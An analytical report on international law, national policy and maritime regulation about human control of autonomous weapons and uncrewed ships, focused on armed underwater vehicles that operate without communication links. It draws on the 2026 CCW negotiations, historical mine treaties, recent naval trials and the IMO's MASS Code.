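Paragraph 25 describes the weapons the report covers. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it as referring to a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without a human operator intervening. In a United Nations transcript from the last evening, the chair explains that a system's capability matters, not its main function or what it was designed for. An AUV that normally requests approval but can attack by itself when the link fails would therefore count as an autonomous weapon.

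The chair also distinguished between a particular group of targets that people have picked out, such as one formation of ships, and a class of targets from which the system selects. The description covers the second kind of system. It therefore covers the patrol's AUV, because the commander chose a type of submarine and the vehicle selected which one to attack. EJIL: Talk! adds that the wording could cover parts of a wider network, since a sensor may count as a component merely because it can feed data to a weapon. That might include a listening device on the seabed.

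Press reports described heavy cuts on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites a Washington Post report based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. The Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed requirements for weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably", for users to consider ethics, and for people to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) puts the changes in the final 15 hours.

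Austria confirmed part of this on the record the following week. In the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate complains that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few unnamed delegations had introduced "partly fundamental" changes at the last minute.

The adopted report kept the overall requirement for human control and lost only some of the wording, although Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from South Korea, reported that the wording had disappeared. When the chair presented the report, the summary included a requirement of "control and human judgment" and described how people exercise them. It also included prohibitions and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

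In its statement on the last evening, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those that use the word "must". In the July draft, that paragraph held the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) still allowed a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. The clause on mission parameters was therefore probably still in the text, since Türkiye would otherwise have had little reason to mention it.

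| Provision | Evidence about the adopted report |
|---|---|
| Ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Apparently kept, in mandatory wording |
| Human judgement and control | Kept, reworded as "control and human judgement" |
| Limits on duration and area | Under discussion early in the final week; not itemised in the chair's summary |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing from the chair's proposal early in the final week; the Red Cross and others asked for its return |
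| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Apparently still present hours before adoption |
| Timely deactivation and/or self-deactivation | Not mentioned by the chair or by Türkiye |
| Predictable and reliable operation (July draft) | Reportedly cut |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Reportedly cut |
| Human review of targets before a strike | Reportedly cut |

The chair's summary and Türkiye's statement leave it unclear whether the limits on scale and the deactivation clause remain, but neither provision would have made a link compulsory. Of the provisions in the table, the review of targets before a strike comes closest to requiring a link, because a vehicle that finds its target in the ninth hour has to contact someone who can review it. Its removal therefore matters more for underwater weapons than the other reported cuts. The removal of the words "predictable"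 and "reliable" also matters, because nobody can correct an unpredictable weapon while it is out of contact.

### Why the order of the words mattered

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the same final session, shows that the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" mattered to delegates. Israel argued that the old phrase was easy to read as requiring continuous human control of a weapon. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

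Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need, and that human judgement is the critical element. On the British view, a boundary enforced by software can count as control if it carries out a person's legal judgement, which would make it easier to say that a vehicle out of contact is under control.

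Another proposal would have required people to remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore called this impossible in practice, because an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond. That is a good objection for air defence, but a twelve-hour patrol allows more time, and its problem is the lack of a communications link. A rule could treat the two differently, for instance by requiring periodic contact only on long missions.

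Canada accepted both direct and indirect control, before or during an attack, depending on the context. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural". Türkiye recorded its understanding that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase.

The ICRC took a position between these. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. That is less than the supervision and timely deactivation it has recommended since 2021, but the two positions are compatible because those recommendations are for new rules, while its statement to the group was about what it thinks the law already requires. The ICRC also insisted that the measures in the text were a minimum and that states should not treat them as optional, whereas Canada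 did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the paragraph on the human role. It later judged, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

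Many governments agreed. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support grew from 42 countries, which made a joint statement in September 2025, to more than 70 a year later. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to Jurist, a legal news service, its count includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

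Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the call for a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that they wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the CCW committee proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

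Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was not designed for machines that choose targets, and that without one, countries will interpret the law differently. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Panama argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when an attack violates the law. For underwater weapons, a treaty could settle two questions that Article 57 leaves open, namely how long a vehicle may stay out of contact and whether it must listen for a recall.

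Russia maintains that existing law fully covers these weapons and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also believes that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. In earlier talks, the United States had argued that what matters is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that they can sometimes do so more precisely than a person using manual controls.

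Both governments are right that the law already applies, and more precise weapons could spare civilians. But if each state decides for itself what control means, outsiders have little basis to object when a navy sends an armed vehicle away for a month.

The ICRC wants a treaty with prohibitions that go beyond existing law. In its August working paper, it judged the July draft strong enough to start negotiations, but objected that the draft lacked two limits the ICRC had recommended in 2021: a ban on targeting people, and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature.

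The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. On 21 November, its members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. They left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A navy planning a silent mission will probably have no new binding CCW rule to follow for at least the next two years.

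### American and British policy

There is no treaty, so national policies provide some of the detail. The 2012 Pentagon directive mentioned earlier, which calls for "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, is Directive 3000.09, and its last published revision is from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

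Under the directive, testing must ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A vehicle out of contact cannot get that input, so it must then end the engagement. The directive sets no numerical limit on the time or area.

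Its rule on lost communications covers semi-autonomous weapons carried by uncrewed vehicles. If contact fails or deteriorates, such a weapon must not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. For example, if an operator selects one submarine and the link then fails, the weapon may still attack that submarine, but not another that it finds an hour later.

The rule prevents a weapon from gaining more freedom because its link has failed. It does not apply to a weapon the Pentagon has already approved as autonomous, as the patrol's AUV would have to be. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

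These rules may soon change. Tan's article for Xinhua reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update of the directive within 90 days. By late September the government had not published an updated version. The definitions are among the parts that may be revised. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) argues for updating them without starting again. Changing the definition of "semi-autonomous" could have practical effects at sea, because that definition determines which weapons the lost-communications rule covers.

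British policy is less specific. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts either real-time supervision or operating limits that people set in advance. Neither country's policy would necessarily rule out the silent patrol. The American directive would at least require the vehicle to stop at its time and area limits, while the British statement leaves officials to decide which limits the context calls for.

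## Mines, torpedoes and armed uncrewed submarines

Long before anyone proposed an armed AUV, navies used weapons they could not call back. A crew lays a sea mine and sails away, and the mine may explode months later under a ship the crew never saw. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted through fishing grounds and shipping routes after the fighting ended. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegates said such mines had killed 500 to 600 of their countrymen.

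### The one-hour rule of 1907

The conference produced Hague Convention VIII, a treaty on contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them";
- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings;
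- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

The 1907 treaty set an early rule for loss of control by requiring drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their layer's control. Nobody could send a drifting mine an order at the time, so the treaty relied on a mechanism inside the mine to disarm it. The one-hour limit also restricts how far the danger can spread. In a one-knot current, a drifting mine travels 1.9 km in an hour but 44 km in a day.

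The treaty sets looser rules for anchored mines, which may stay dangerous for as long as their moorings hold. Article 3 only requires warring states to do their utmost to make them harmless after a limited time. If a state stops watching its mines, it must warn shipping of the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. The negotiators could accept an unwatched weapon if it stayed in one place and sailors could find out where it was.

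An armed AUV moves, like a drifting mine, but it can also steer, hold fire and estimate its own position. The one-hour limit would therefore be too strict for it. The rule on broken moorings is a better model. A vehicle that could no longer confirm it was inside its permitted area would disarm itself, as an anchored mine must when it breaks loose.

The treaty has large gaps. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, a historical study, points out that the treaty does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure without being touched. The study also finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. One reason is that it binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it. Britain and the United States ratified it in 1909, according to the FCDO's *International Convention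 Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1910) and the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). But Russia is not among the signatories in the US Department of Defense's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), which was enough to make the treaty inapplicable in the First World War.

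Article 2, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy, forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy can avoid the ban by having a second purpose. More important for autonomous weapons, Article 1 covers when a weapon must stop being dangerous but not what it may hit before then. It allows an anchored contact mine to stay in place even though the mine would sink a ferry as readily as a warship.

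The historical study concludes that the treaty nevertheless influenced customary law. The San Remo Manual keeps the one-hour limit for free-floating mines and does not confine its rules to contact mines. It also calls for mines to neutralise themselves when they break loose or when "control over them is otherwise lost". Lawyers could disagree about whether control over an AUV is lost in this sense during a planned silent patrol. Its commander could argue that they still controlled it through its orders, and a critic could reply that control ended with the last message.

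### Who chooses the target, and when

Human control of a torpedo can diminish during a single attack. Janes, a defence publisher, describes Britain's Spearfish as a wire-guided torpedo for use against submarines and ships. The Royal Navy describes the wire as a fibre-optic guidance link to the submarine that fired the torpedo. While the wire is intact, the crew can use the submarine's sensors to correct the torpedo's course or direct it away from the wrong ship.

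If the wire breaks or the crew cuts it, the torpedo homes by itself. Its sonar listens for the target or sends out pulses and follows the echoes. The crew has chosen the target, but the torpedo's software now picks out which sound or echo comes from that target, and nobody can correct a mistake. There is little time for mistakes, however, because a torpedo at 50 knots covers 15 km in just under ten minutes. A fishing boat at 10 knots moves 3 km in that time.

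Some mines release a torpedo. The American Mk 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War weapon, was a capsule moored in deep water with a Mk 46 torpedo inside. Its acoustic sensors distinguished submarines from surface ships, and it released the torpedo when it detected a submarine. The people who laid it chose the location and the type of target, but not the particular submarine.

| Weapon | Who chooses the particular target | When | Can people still stop it? |
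|---|---|---|---|
| Wire-guided torpedo | The crew | Before launch, with corrections during the run | Yes, while the wire holds |
| Torpedo homing after its wire is cut | The crew, though software picks out the echo | Before launch; the software follows minutes later | No |
| Mine that releases a torpedo | The mine's software, within a class that people chose | Up to months after laying | Usually not |
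| Armed AUV on a silent patrol | The vehicle's software, within a class that people chose | Hours or weeks after departure | Only if it can receive a recall |

The armed AUV has most in common with CAPTOR, which also selects a target while out of contact, so that ability alone does not make the AUV unprecedented. CAPTOR is a limited precedent, however, because a mine stays where its crew left it and a warning on a chart can keep civilians away. An AUV moves around in search of targets, and a navy that announced its exact route would lose the benefit of hiding it.

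### XV Excalibur

The Royal Navy's XV Excalibur is a 12-metre, 19-tonne uncrewed submarine. The British government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing as autonomous submarine XV Excalibur handed to Royal Navy* describes it as an experimental vessel for building trust in autonomy and testing military equipment. Two of its trials might look like evidence that people can control an armed vehicle from far away.

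In the first, operators at a centre in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from Excalibur's home in Plymouth, controlled the vehicle in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) dates the test to July 2025 and says it included communicating with the vehicle while it was submerged. Barton, in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*, dates it to August and reports that the operators were from the Royal Navy.

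The Royal Navy's account does not identify the link, but the signal must have travelled most of the way by satellite or cable, because sound would take about three hours to cover 10,000 miles of water. A fibre-optic cable of that length adds a delay of about 0.08 seconds, while sound takes 0.67 seconds to travel a single kilometre through sea water. The distance to Australia was therefore easier to cover than the underwater stretch near the vehicle. On a patrol far from friendly forces, there may be no buoy or ship near the vehicle to relay the signal.

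In the second trial, on 13 September 2026, Excalibur fired an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland. Allison (2026), in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, reports that it was an exercise torpedo. The British government called it the first time Britain or the United States had launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. The engineers wanted to prove that the mechanical, electrical and software connections between the weapon and the vehicle worked.

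Neither Allison nor Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reports how the operators kept in contact with Excalibur or who authorised the launch, although both quote official statements. A person may have sent the order to fire seconds beforehand, or may have approved a programme that included the launch as a timed step. The successful firing does not show which of these very different kinds of control was used.

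Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* adds that Excalibur had a special management system "to fire and control" the torpedo. A submarine's crew can watch an attack develop through the torpedo's guidance wire, but on Excalibur the wire would end at a computer. A distant operator could use the wire only through a second link to the vehicle, and a two-minute exchange, as in the earlier 10 km example, would be too slow for steering a torpedo. Excalibur's software could still correct the torpedo through the wire, but that would not give a person control.

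Naval Today reports that the next phase, Project CUTLASS, will use a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL, and will examine "command and control architectures" as well as tactics. Engineers can reasonably check that a torpedo leaves its tube safely before they settle how to command it in war, but this means the September trial provides no evidence about wartime command. The trials with Australia and Scotland both show what people can do with a vehicle under test, but neither tested control during a long period without communication.

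Uncrewed submarines may also become able to operate for longer without contact. After the Australian exercise, Excalibur went to sea with a quantum clock. More accurate timekeeping helps a submerged vehicle navigate without satellite positions. According to the government's account, this lets a submarine stay submerged and hidden for longer. It also removes a reason to surface, when the vehicle could have received new orders.

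### Armed boats under jamming

Ukrainian operators steer uncrewed boats full of explosives towards Russian ships in the Black Sea, using video sent by satellite. In September 2022, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, several of these boats lost their Starlink connection as they approached the Russian fleet at Sevastopol and washed ashore without exploding. The connection failed because SpaceX had not activated its service near Crimea, but jamming could have had the same effect.

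Jamming is most likely to succeed near the target, where the defenders have their equipment and the attacker most needs a clear picture. A boat travelling at 40 knots is still about 1.2 km away a minute before impact. If it loses its picture then and holds its course, it will probably miss a warship moving at 20 knots, which covers about 600 m in that minute.

If the boat stops instead, it becomes a drifting explosive, the danger the one-hour rule was meant to limit. Its designers could apply the same solution by having it disarm itself after a fixed time. They could also give it software that keeps homing on the ship the operator selected before the jamming began. The boat would then resemble a torpedo after its wire is cut, and this would be easier to justify than letting it look for another ship. In a crowded harbour, however, the software might mistake a tanker beside the warship for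 the warship itself, and the operator, no longer receiving a picture, could not notice the error.

Ukraine has also attacked the Russian fleet under water, using "Sub Sea Baby" drones. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, cites this as a reminder that Excalibur's launch was a first for the allies but not for war at sea. A submerged drone is beyond the reach of radio jammers, but also of its operator's radio.

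### When the mother ship is lost

Uncrewed vessels often depend on a mother ship, which carries their operators or relays their messages. In October 2026, a US aircraft carrier and its escorts took an uncrewed surface vessel with them for the first time. The navy has not disclosed which vessel they took or what it carried. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to such vessels if an enemy sinks the ship that controls them.

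If the captain of a crewed warship dies, the next officer takes over and already knows the ship's orders and surroundings. A replacement for a lost mother ship needs the codes to command the uncrewed vessel, a link that can reach it, and an up-to-date record of what its previous operators had allowed it to do. The uncrewed vessel cannot tell whether its mother ship has sunk, is being jammed or has switched off its radios to hide. If it accepted commands from any ship that offered to take over, an enemy could try to gain control by posing as a friendly ship.

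A navy can settle the order of succession in advance and let control of navigation pass automatically, because a drifting vessel endangers everyone nearby. Permission to attack should not pass automatically, because the new commander has not examined the reasons for it. Suppose the mother ship allows an uncrewed boat to attack a particular frigate until 14:00, and an enemy sinks the mother ship at 13:10. A second ship makes contact at 13:40, which gives its commander 20 minutes to confirm or cancel the permission. If no ship makes contact, the permission still ends at 14:00. If the permission had no end time, the boat could keep looking for the frigate after the people who authorized the attack had died.

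Under water, a replacement may also have to travel before it can take over. A ship 100 km away needs more than two hours at 25 knots to reach the vehicle's position. Distances in the Pacific can be far greater. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, warned that uncrewed systems that had worked on land in Ukraine would face "5,000nmi of Pacific". At the same speed, a ship takes more than eight days to cross that distance.

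### Three weeks without contact

*Military autonomous underwater vehicles* (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022) examines two missions by small AUVs in a war between two fictional countries, Southland and Northland. Both missions last three weeks without human contact. The route passes islands, fishing areas, shipping lanes, a demilitarised zone and the waters of a neutral country. In the first mission, an unarmed AUV records the ships that enter and leave a Northland harbour, then brings the information home. In the second, an armed AUV attacks designated ships at the same harbour, then reports whether it succeeded.

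Many of the risks are the same for both. An AUV that navigates badly may enter neutral waters or the demilitarised zone, and one that cannot avoid obstacles may end up in a fishing net. Over three weeks, an undetected current of 0.2 knots would carry the vehicle 187 km off course unless it had another way to check its position.

Tärnholm and Liwång consider the unarmed AUV unlikely to do much harm, so its owners mainly need control to make the mission succeed. At the wrong harbour, it would collect useless information, whereas the armed AUV may attack the wrong ships. Tärnholm and Liwång compare the armed AUV with a torpedo, which people also cannot recall. People weigh a torpedo's consequences before launching it, but the AUV can choose a target from information it gathers later. Tärnholm and Liwång suggest that the long delay between launch and the use of force could make the AUV more controversial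 than a weapon that acts at once, and could affect the ability to abort the mission.

They also report Sparrow and Lucas's argument that telling lawful targets from unlawful ones may be easier at sea than on land, because there are fewer objects to confuse and sonar can often distinguish warships from civilian vessels. Sparrow and Lucas list difficult exceptions, including neutral warships, surrendering ships and merchant ships carrying enemy troops. A sound profile is little help with any of these because, for example, a ship's engines sound much the same before and after its crew surrenders.

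Tärnholm and Liwång think that people judge such vehicles too harshly by comparing a machine's worst possible mistake with a human's average performance. They recommend first using unarmed AUVs in real operations to measure their reliability. This is good advice, and an unarmed mission could serve as a rehearsal for an armed one if the vehicle recorded which ships it would have attacked. Suppose 40 ships a day use the harbour, or 840 in three weeks, and the vehicle makes no mistakes. If each ship is an independent test, the navy can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.36 per cent. That limit is equivalent to three ships in 840, so one perfect rehearsal cannot rule out three wrongful attacks on an armed mission of the same length.

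### A week in a strait

*From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) describes a detachment of marines on a remote island that sends armed AUVs into a strategic waterway to attack "enemy surface traffic" autonomously. That phrase is broader than the law of war allows, because it includes enemy merchant ships, which are not automatically lawful targets. The setting is still a useful test because warships and civilians are close together in a strait.

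Suppose a navy at war sends one armed AUV to guard a strait for a week. Its orders are to attack enemy submarines that match a stored sound profile. It patrols across the shipping lane, where 50 civilian ships pass each day, and can neither send nor receive messages. Tests suggest that each passing ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling victim to a wrongful attack, either because the vehicle mistakes it for a submarine or because it is too close to a real one. Over the week's 350 passages, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

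1 − 0.999³⁵⁰ ≈ 30 per cent

A commander would find this very hard to justify, particularly if ferries use the strait. The table changes one condition at a time. All the figures are assumptions made for comparison. They include an error rate ten times higher for surface targets than for submarines, because surface targets look and sound more like civilian ships.

| Change | Chance of a wrongful attack in the week | Effect on the judgement |
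|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Very hard to justify |
| Targets are surface warships; error rate 1 in 100 | 97% | Clearly unacceptable |
| Warnings reduce traffic to 5 ships a day | 3% | Possibly acceptable for an important military aim |
| Patrol area half as long, still across the lane | 30% | None |
| Patrol area outside the lane; 8 ships a day | 5% | Possibly acceptable, if submarines go there |
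| Vehicle can receive a recall | 30%, unless someone learns of a reason to stop | Better, but not enough by itself |
| Operator approves each attack and stops four in five mistakes | 7% | Much better, if the operator has independent information |

The judgement depends most on the type of target and the amount of civilian traffic. Even limiting targets to submarines needs care, because several navies can operate the same class. China, India and Iran, for example, also operate Russia's Kilo class. A target profile for that class could match a neutral country's submarine, which may lawfully pass through an international strait under water.

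A smaller patrol area helps less in a strait than in open sea. Ships pass through a strait in a line, so just as many cross a shorter patrol area unless it lies outside the shipping lane. Warning ships helps more, and the warning doesn't have to reveal where in the strait the vehicle is. The duty to announce unwatched minefields is a precedent for such a warning.

The value of breaking the silence depends on what people ashore can find out. In a strait this is often a lot, because coastal radar and ships' position signals show surface traffic that an AUV may miss. A navy that holds the coast could also lay acoustic receivers on the seabed and connect them by cable, so a week without contact would be hard to justify. A navy operating off an enemy's coast might not be able to do this.

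In another of Strachan's scenarios, a large AUV requests a decision without revealing itself. After detecting a submarine, it stays silent and releases a much smaller AUV as a messenger, which surfaces and transmits a short report. The crew of a patrol aircraft then combines the report with other data and prepares to attack. The companies Cellula Robotics and ecoSUB demonstrated such a messenger in 2022. If the large AUV were itself armed, an operator could send the answer by sound, since listening does not expose the vehicle. A submarine moving at 5 knots would travel only 1.5 km in ten minutes, so the AUV might still be able to follow it. Each request would use up one messenger, and an AUV with none left would have to hold fire.

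Conditions can also change during the week. Suppose the navy has warned ships away, so that only five a day pass, and sends the vehicle to hunt submarines in silence. After three days a ceasefire reopens the strait and 50 ships a day return. Any attack would now be wrong, even one on an enemy submarine. Without a receiver, the vehicle would stay armed for four more days while 200 civilian ships passed, with an 18 per cent chance of attacking at least one of them. If its permission to attack lasted only a day unless an operator renewed it, that permission would expire within 24 hours of the ceasefire, and the chance would be at most about 5 per cent. But the vehicle would then need a receiver to stay armed for the whole week, and the navy could have used that receiver to order it to stop as soon as the ceasefire began.

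## Merchant ships and civil underwater vehicles

Maritime law rarely uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but it places similar duties on people. Each ship needs a country responsible for it, a qualified master in charge and a proper look-out. The people who wrote these rules assumed that the master and look-out would be on board. A person ashore can now perform many of these duties over a satellite link, but only while the link works.

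### A master in charge

Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the main treaty on the use of the oceans, sets out the duties of the flag state, the country whose flag a ship flies. *Section 1. General Provisions* reproduces the treaty text, which requires that state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships and to take jurisdiction over each ship's master, officers and crew. The paragraph on staffing, which the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) quotes, requires each ship to be "in the charge of a master and officers who possess appropriate qualifications", with a crew that suits its type, size, machinery and equipment.

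Albrecht and colleagues observe that the article implicitly assumes a crewed ship, since it mentions "the manning of ships". But its wording does not require the master to be on board. A flag state could argue that the right crew size for a fully automated ship is zero, as long as a master and officers ashore are in charge. This reading is reasonable while they can steer and stop the ship, but it becomes weaker the longer they are out of contact. A ship with no responsible person anywhere would clearly breach the article.

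A master ashore also makes it harder for the flag state to carry out its duty. Suppose a Norwegian ship has its control room in Poland. Norway can withdraw the master's licence, but its police would need Polish help to enter the room and seize the records.

The adopted text of the IMO's safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, requires a human master to be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and to have "the means to intervene when necessary". The master may work ashore from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if other people are. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

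The master is responsible "at all times", including during an outage when the master can do nothing. This conflicts with the rule described earlier that nobody should bear more responsibility than they can exercise. It is fairer to hold the master responsible for decisions made before the outage, such as approving the route. Under the code, the navigation system may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, so the master has a say in those decisions.

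### Look-out, timely action and good seamanship

The international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREG, apply to ships with and without crews. The MASS Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over others.

Rule 5 of the current *COLREG* (2026) requires every vessel to keep watch constantly by sight, hearing and any other suitable means available. The duty falls on the vessel, so a person ashore could help to fulfil it using cameras and microphones. Sound needs little bandwidth, but video of the whole horizon needs far more. Six high-resolution cameras, each covering 60 degrees, would show about as much detail as a good human eye. At a typical 15 megabits per second each, they would need 90 megabits per second, nine times the capacity of the satellite link in the earlier example. Software would have to compress the pictures or choose among them, so the operator might miss a small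 boat that a sailor on the bridge would have seen.

If the link fails, the person ashore can no longer keep a look-out. The ship's software can keep watching with radar and cameras, and the MASS Code calls for it to do so continuously. But the Code is voluntary and cannot change a binding treaty, so lawyers can still dispute whether software alone satisfies Rule 5.

*COLREG Rules* summarises Rule 8 as requiring that action to avoid a collision be positive and "made in ample time". Satellite latency rarely prevents this. A round trip through a geostationary satellite takes about half a second, during which a ship at 15 knots moves 4 m. Two such ships approaching head-on from 6 nautical miles apart have 12 minutes before they meet. An outage is far more serious, because the same ship travels 28 km in an hour without contact.

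Under Rule 7, a vessel must assume that a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt. An operator whose picture has frozen has good reason for doubt, so the regulations require more caution when the link is poor, much as they do in fog. The operator should slow the ship if a command can still get through. Otherwise, the ship's own software has to slow it down.

Good seamanship is harder to define. Rule 2 does not excuse a vessel for neglecting a precaution "required by ordinary practice of seamanship", as the *COLREG Rules* summary puts it. Much of this practice is unwritten. An experienced master might give a fishing boat extra room because its crew are busy hauling nets and may not be watching. A master ashore can have the same experience and often apply it well before the link matters. For example, a prudent master would not send a ship into a narrow channel if its satellite connection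 had failed twice that morning.

### The MASS Code in December 2026

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It remains voluntary, though ships that follow it must still obey the binding treaties. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, 2026).

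Those dates may slip, as several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to the committee's report, published by IMO. IMO wants to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary version before it writes the mandatory one, but in May its working group ran out of time to plan how to do so. The committee will return to this at its next meeting, scheduled for 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026).

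The code requires a remote operations centre to hold a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The accompanying record describes the equipment and quality of the link. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those in the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review the approval. Only one location may control a ship at a time, which avoids conflicting orders.

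Besides meeting the general bandwidth and latency requirements mentioned earlier, the link must keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls for another reason, the most important data take priority. The requirements can differ between phases of a voyage, so a ship might need a better link in a harbour than in mid-ocean.

A second link can greatly reduce the time without contact. If one link works 99 per cent of the time, it is down for about 88 hours a year. Two such links that fail independently are down together for about 53 minutes a year. But two terminals that use the same satellite company do not fail independently, as the worldwide Starlink outage of August 2025 showed.

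The code sets no maximum latency, minimum data rate or longest permitted outage. The shipowner proposes these limits and the flag state approves them, so two countries could approve very different links for similar ships. During the committee's discussion, some speakers thought the code did not cover connectivity well enough. They called for an analysis of network capacity and for oversight like that applied to the international system for distress calls at sea.

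### What happens when the link fails

For each ship, the owner and the flag state agree on an "operational envelope", which sets out the places and the weather, traffic and communications conditions in which it can operate safely. A ship that can no longer stay within the envelope must enter a "fallback state", such as waiting at anchor. Designers must define this state beforehand and be able to test it, and it must avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. A risky operation may need several independent fallback states. If the fallback fails too, contingency plans apply.

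If the envelope allows a ship to sail without contact, losing the link puts the ship only in a "degraded state", and it may continue without triggering a fallback. An owner who obtains approval for a wide envelope can therefore keep a ship moving through long outages. The flag state should examine this part of the application especially closely, because it determines how long the ship may travel without anyone able to intervene.

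Under another provision, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over the responsibilities" of the autonomous functions. Taken literally, this would exclude every crewless ship, since any link can fail. But the code also requires machinery that can tolerate a lost connection, so it evidently allows for some outages. The sensible reading is that operators must be able to take over whenever the link works, and that the fallback state must keep the ship safe when it doesn't.

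### Losing contact in a busy channel

Suppose an uncrewed 150 m cargo ship is travelling at 10 knots in a channel 300 m wide, on its own side and 75 m from the edge. The channel bends one nautical mile ahead, and another ship is following one nautical mile behind at the same speed. The link to the control centre then fails. Each of the four simplest responses, discussed earlier for underwater vehicles, would endanger somebody.

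If the ship stops, the one behind will reach it about six minutes later unless the following ship's crew react. The stopped ship also loses its steering, so a half-knot current across the channel would carry it 75 m, and onto the bank, in just under five minutes.

Anchoring limits the drift but may block the channel. With 100 m of chain out, the ship's stern could swing up to about 250 m from the anchor. The collision regulations require vessels to avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow. An anchor can also damage seabed cables. The MASS Code requires a ship in a fallback state to be able to drop its anchor automatically or on remote command, but only automatic anchoring works during a link outage.

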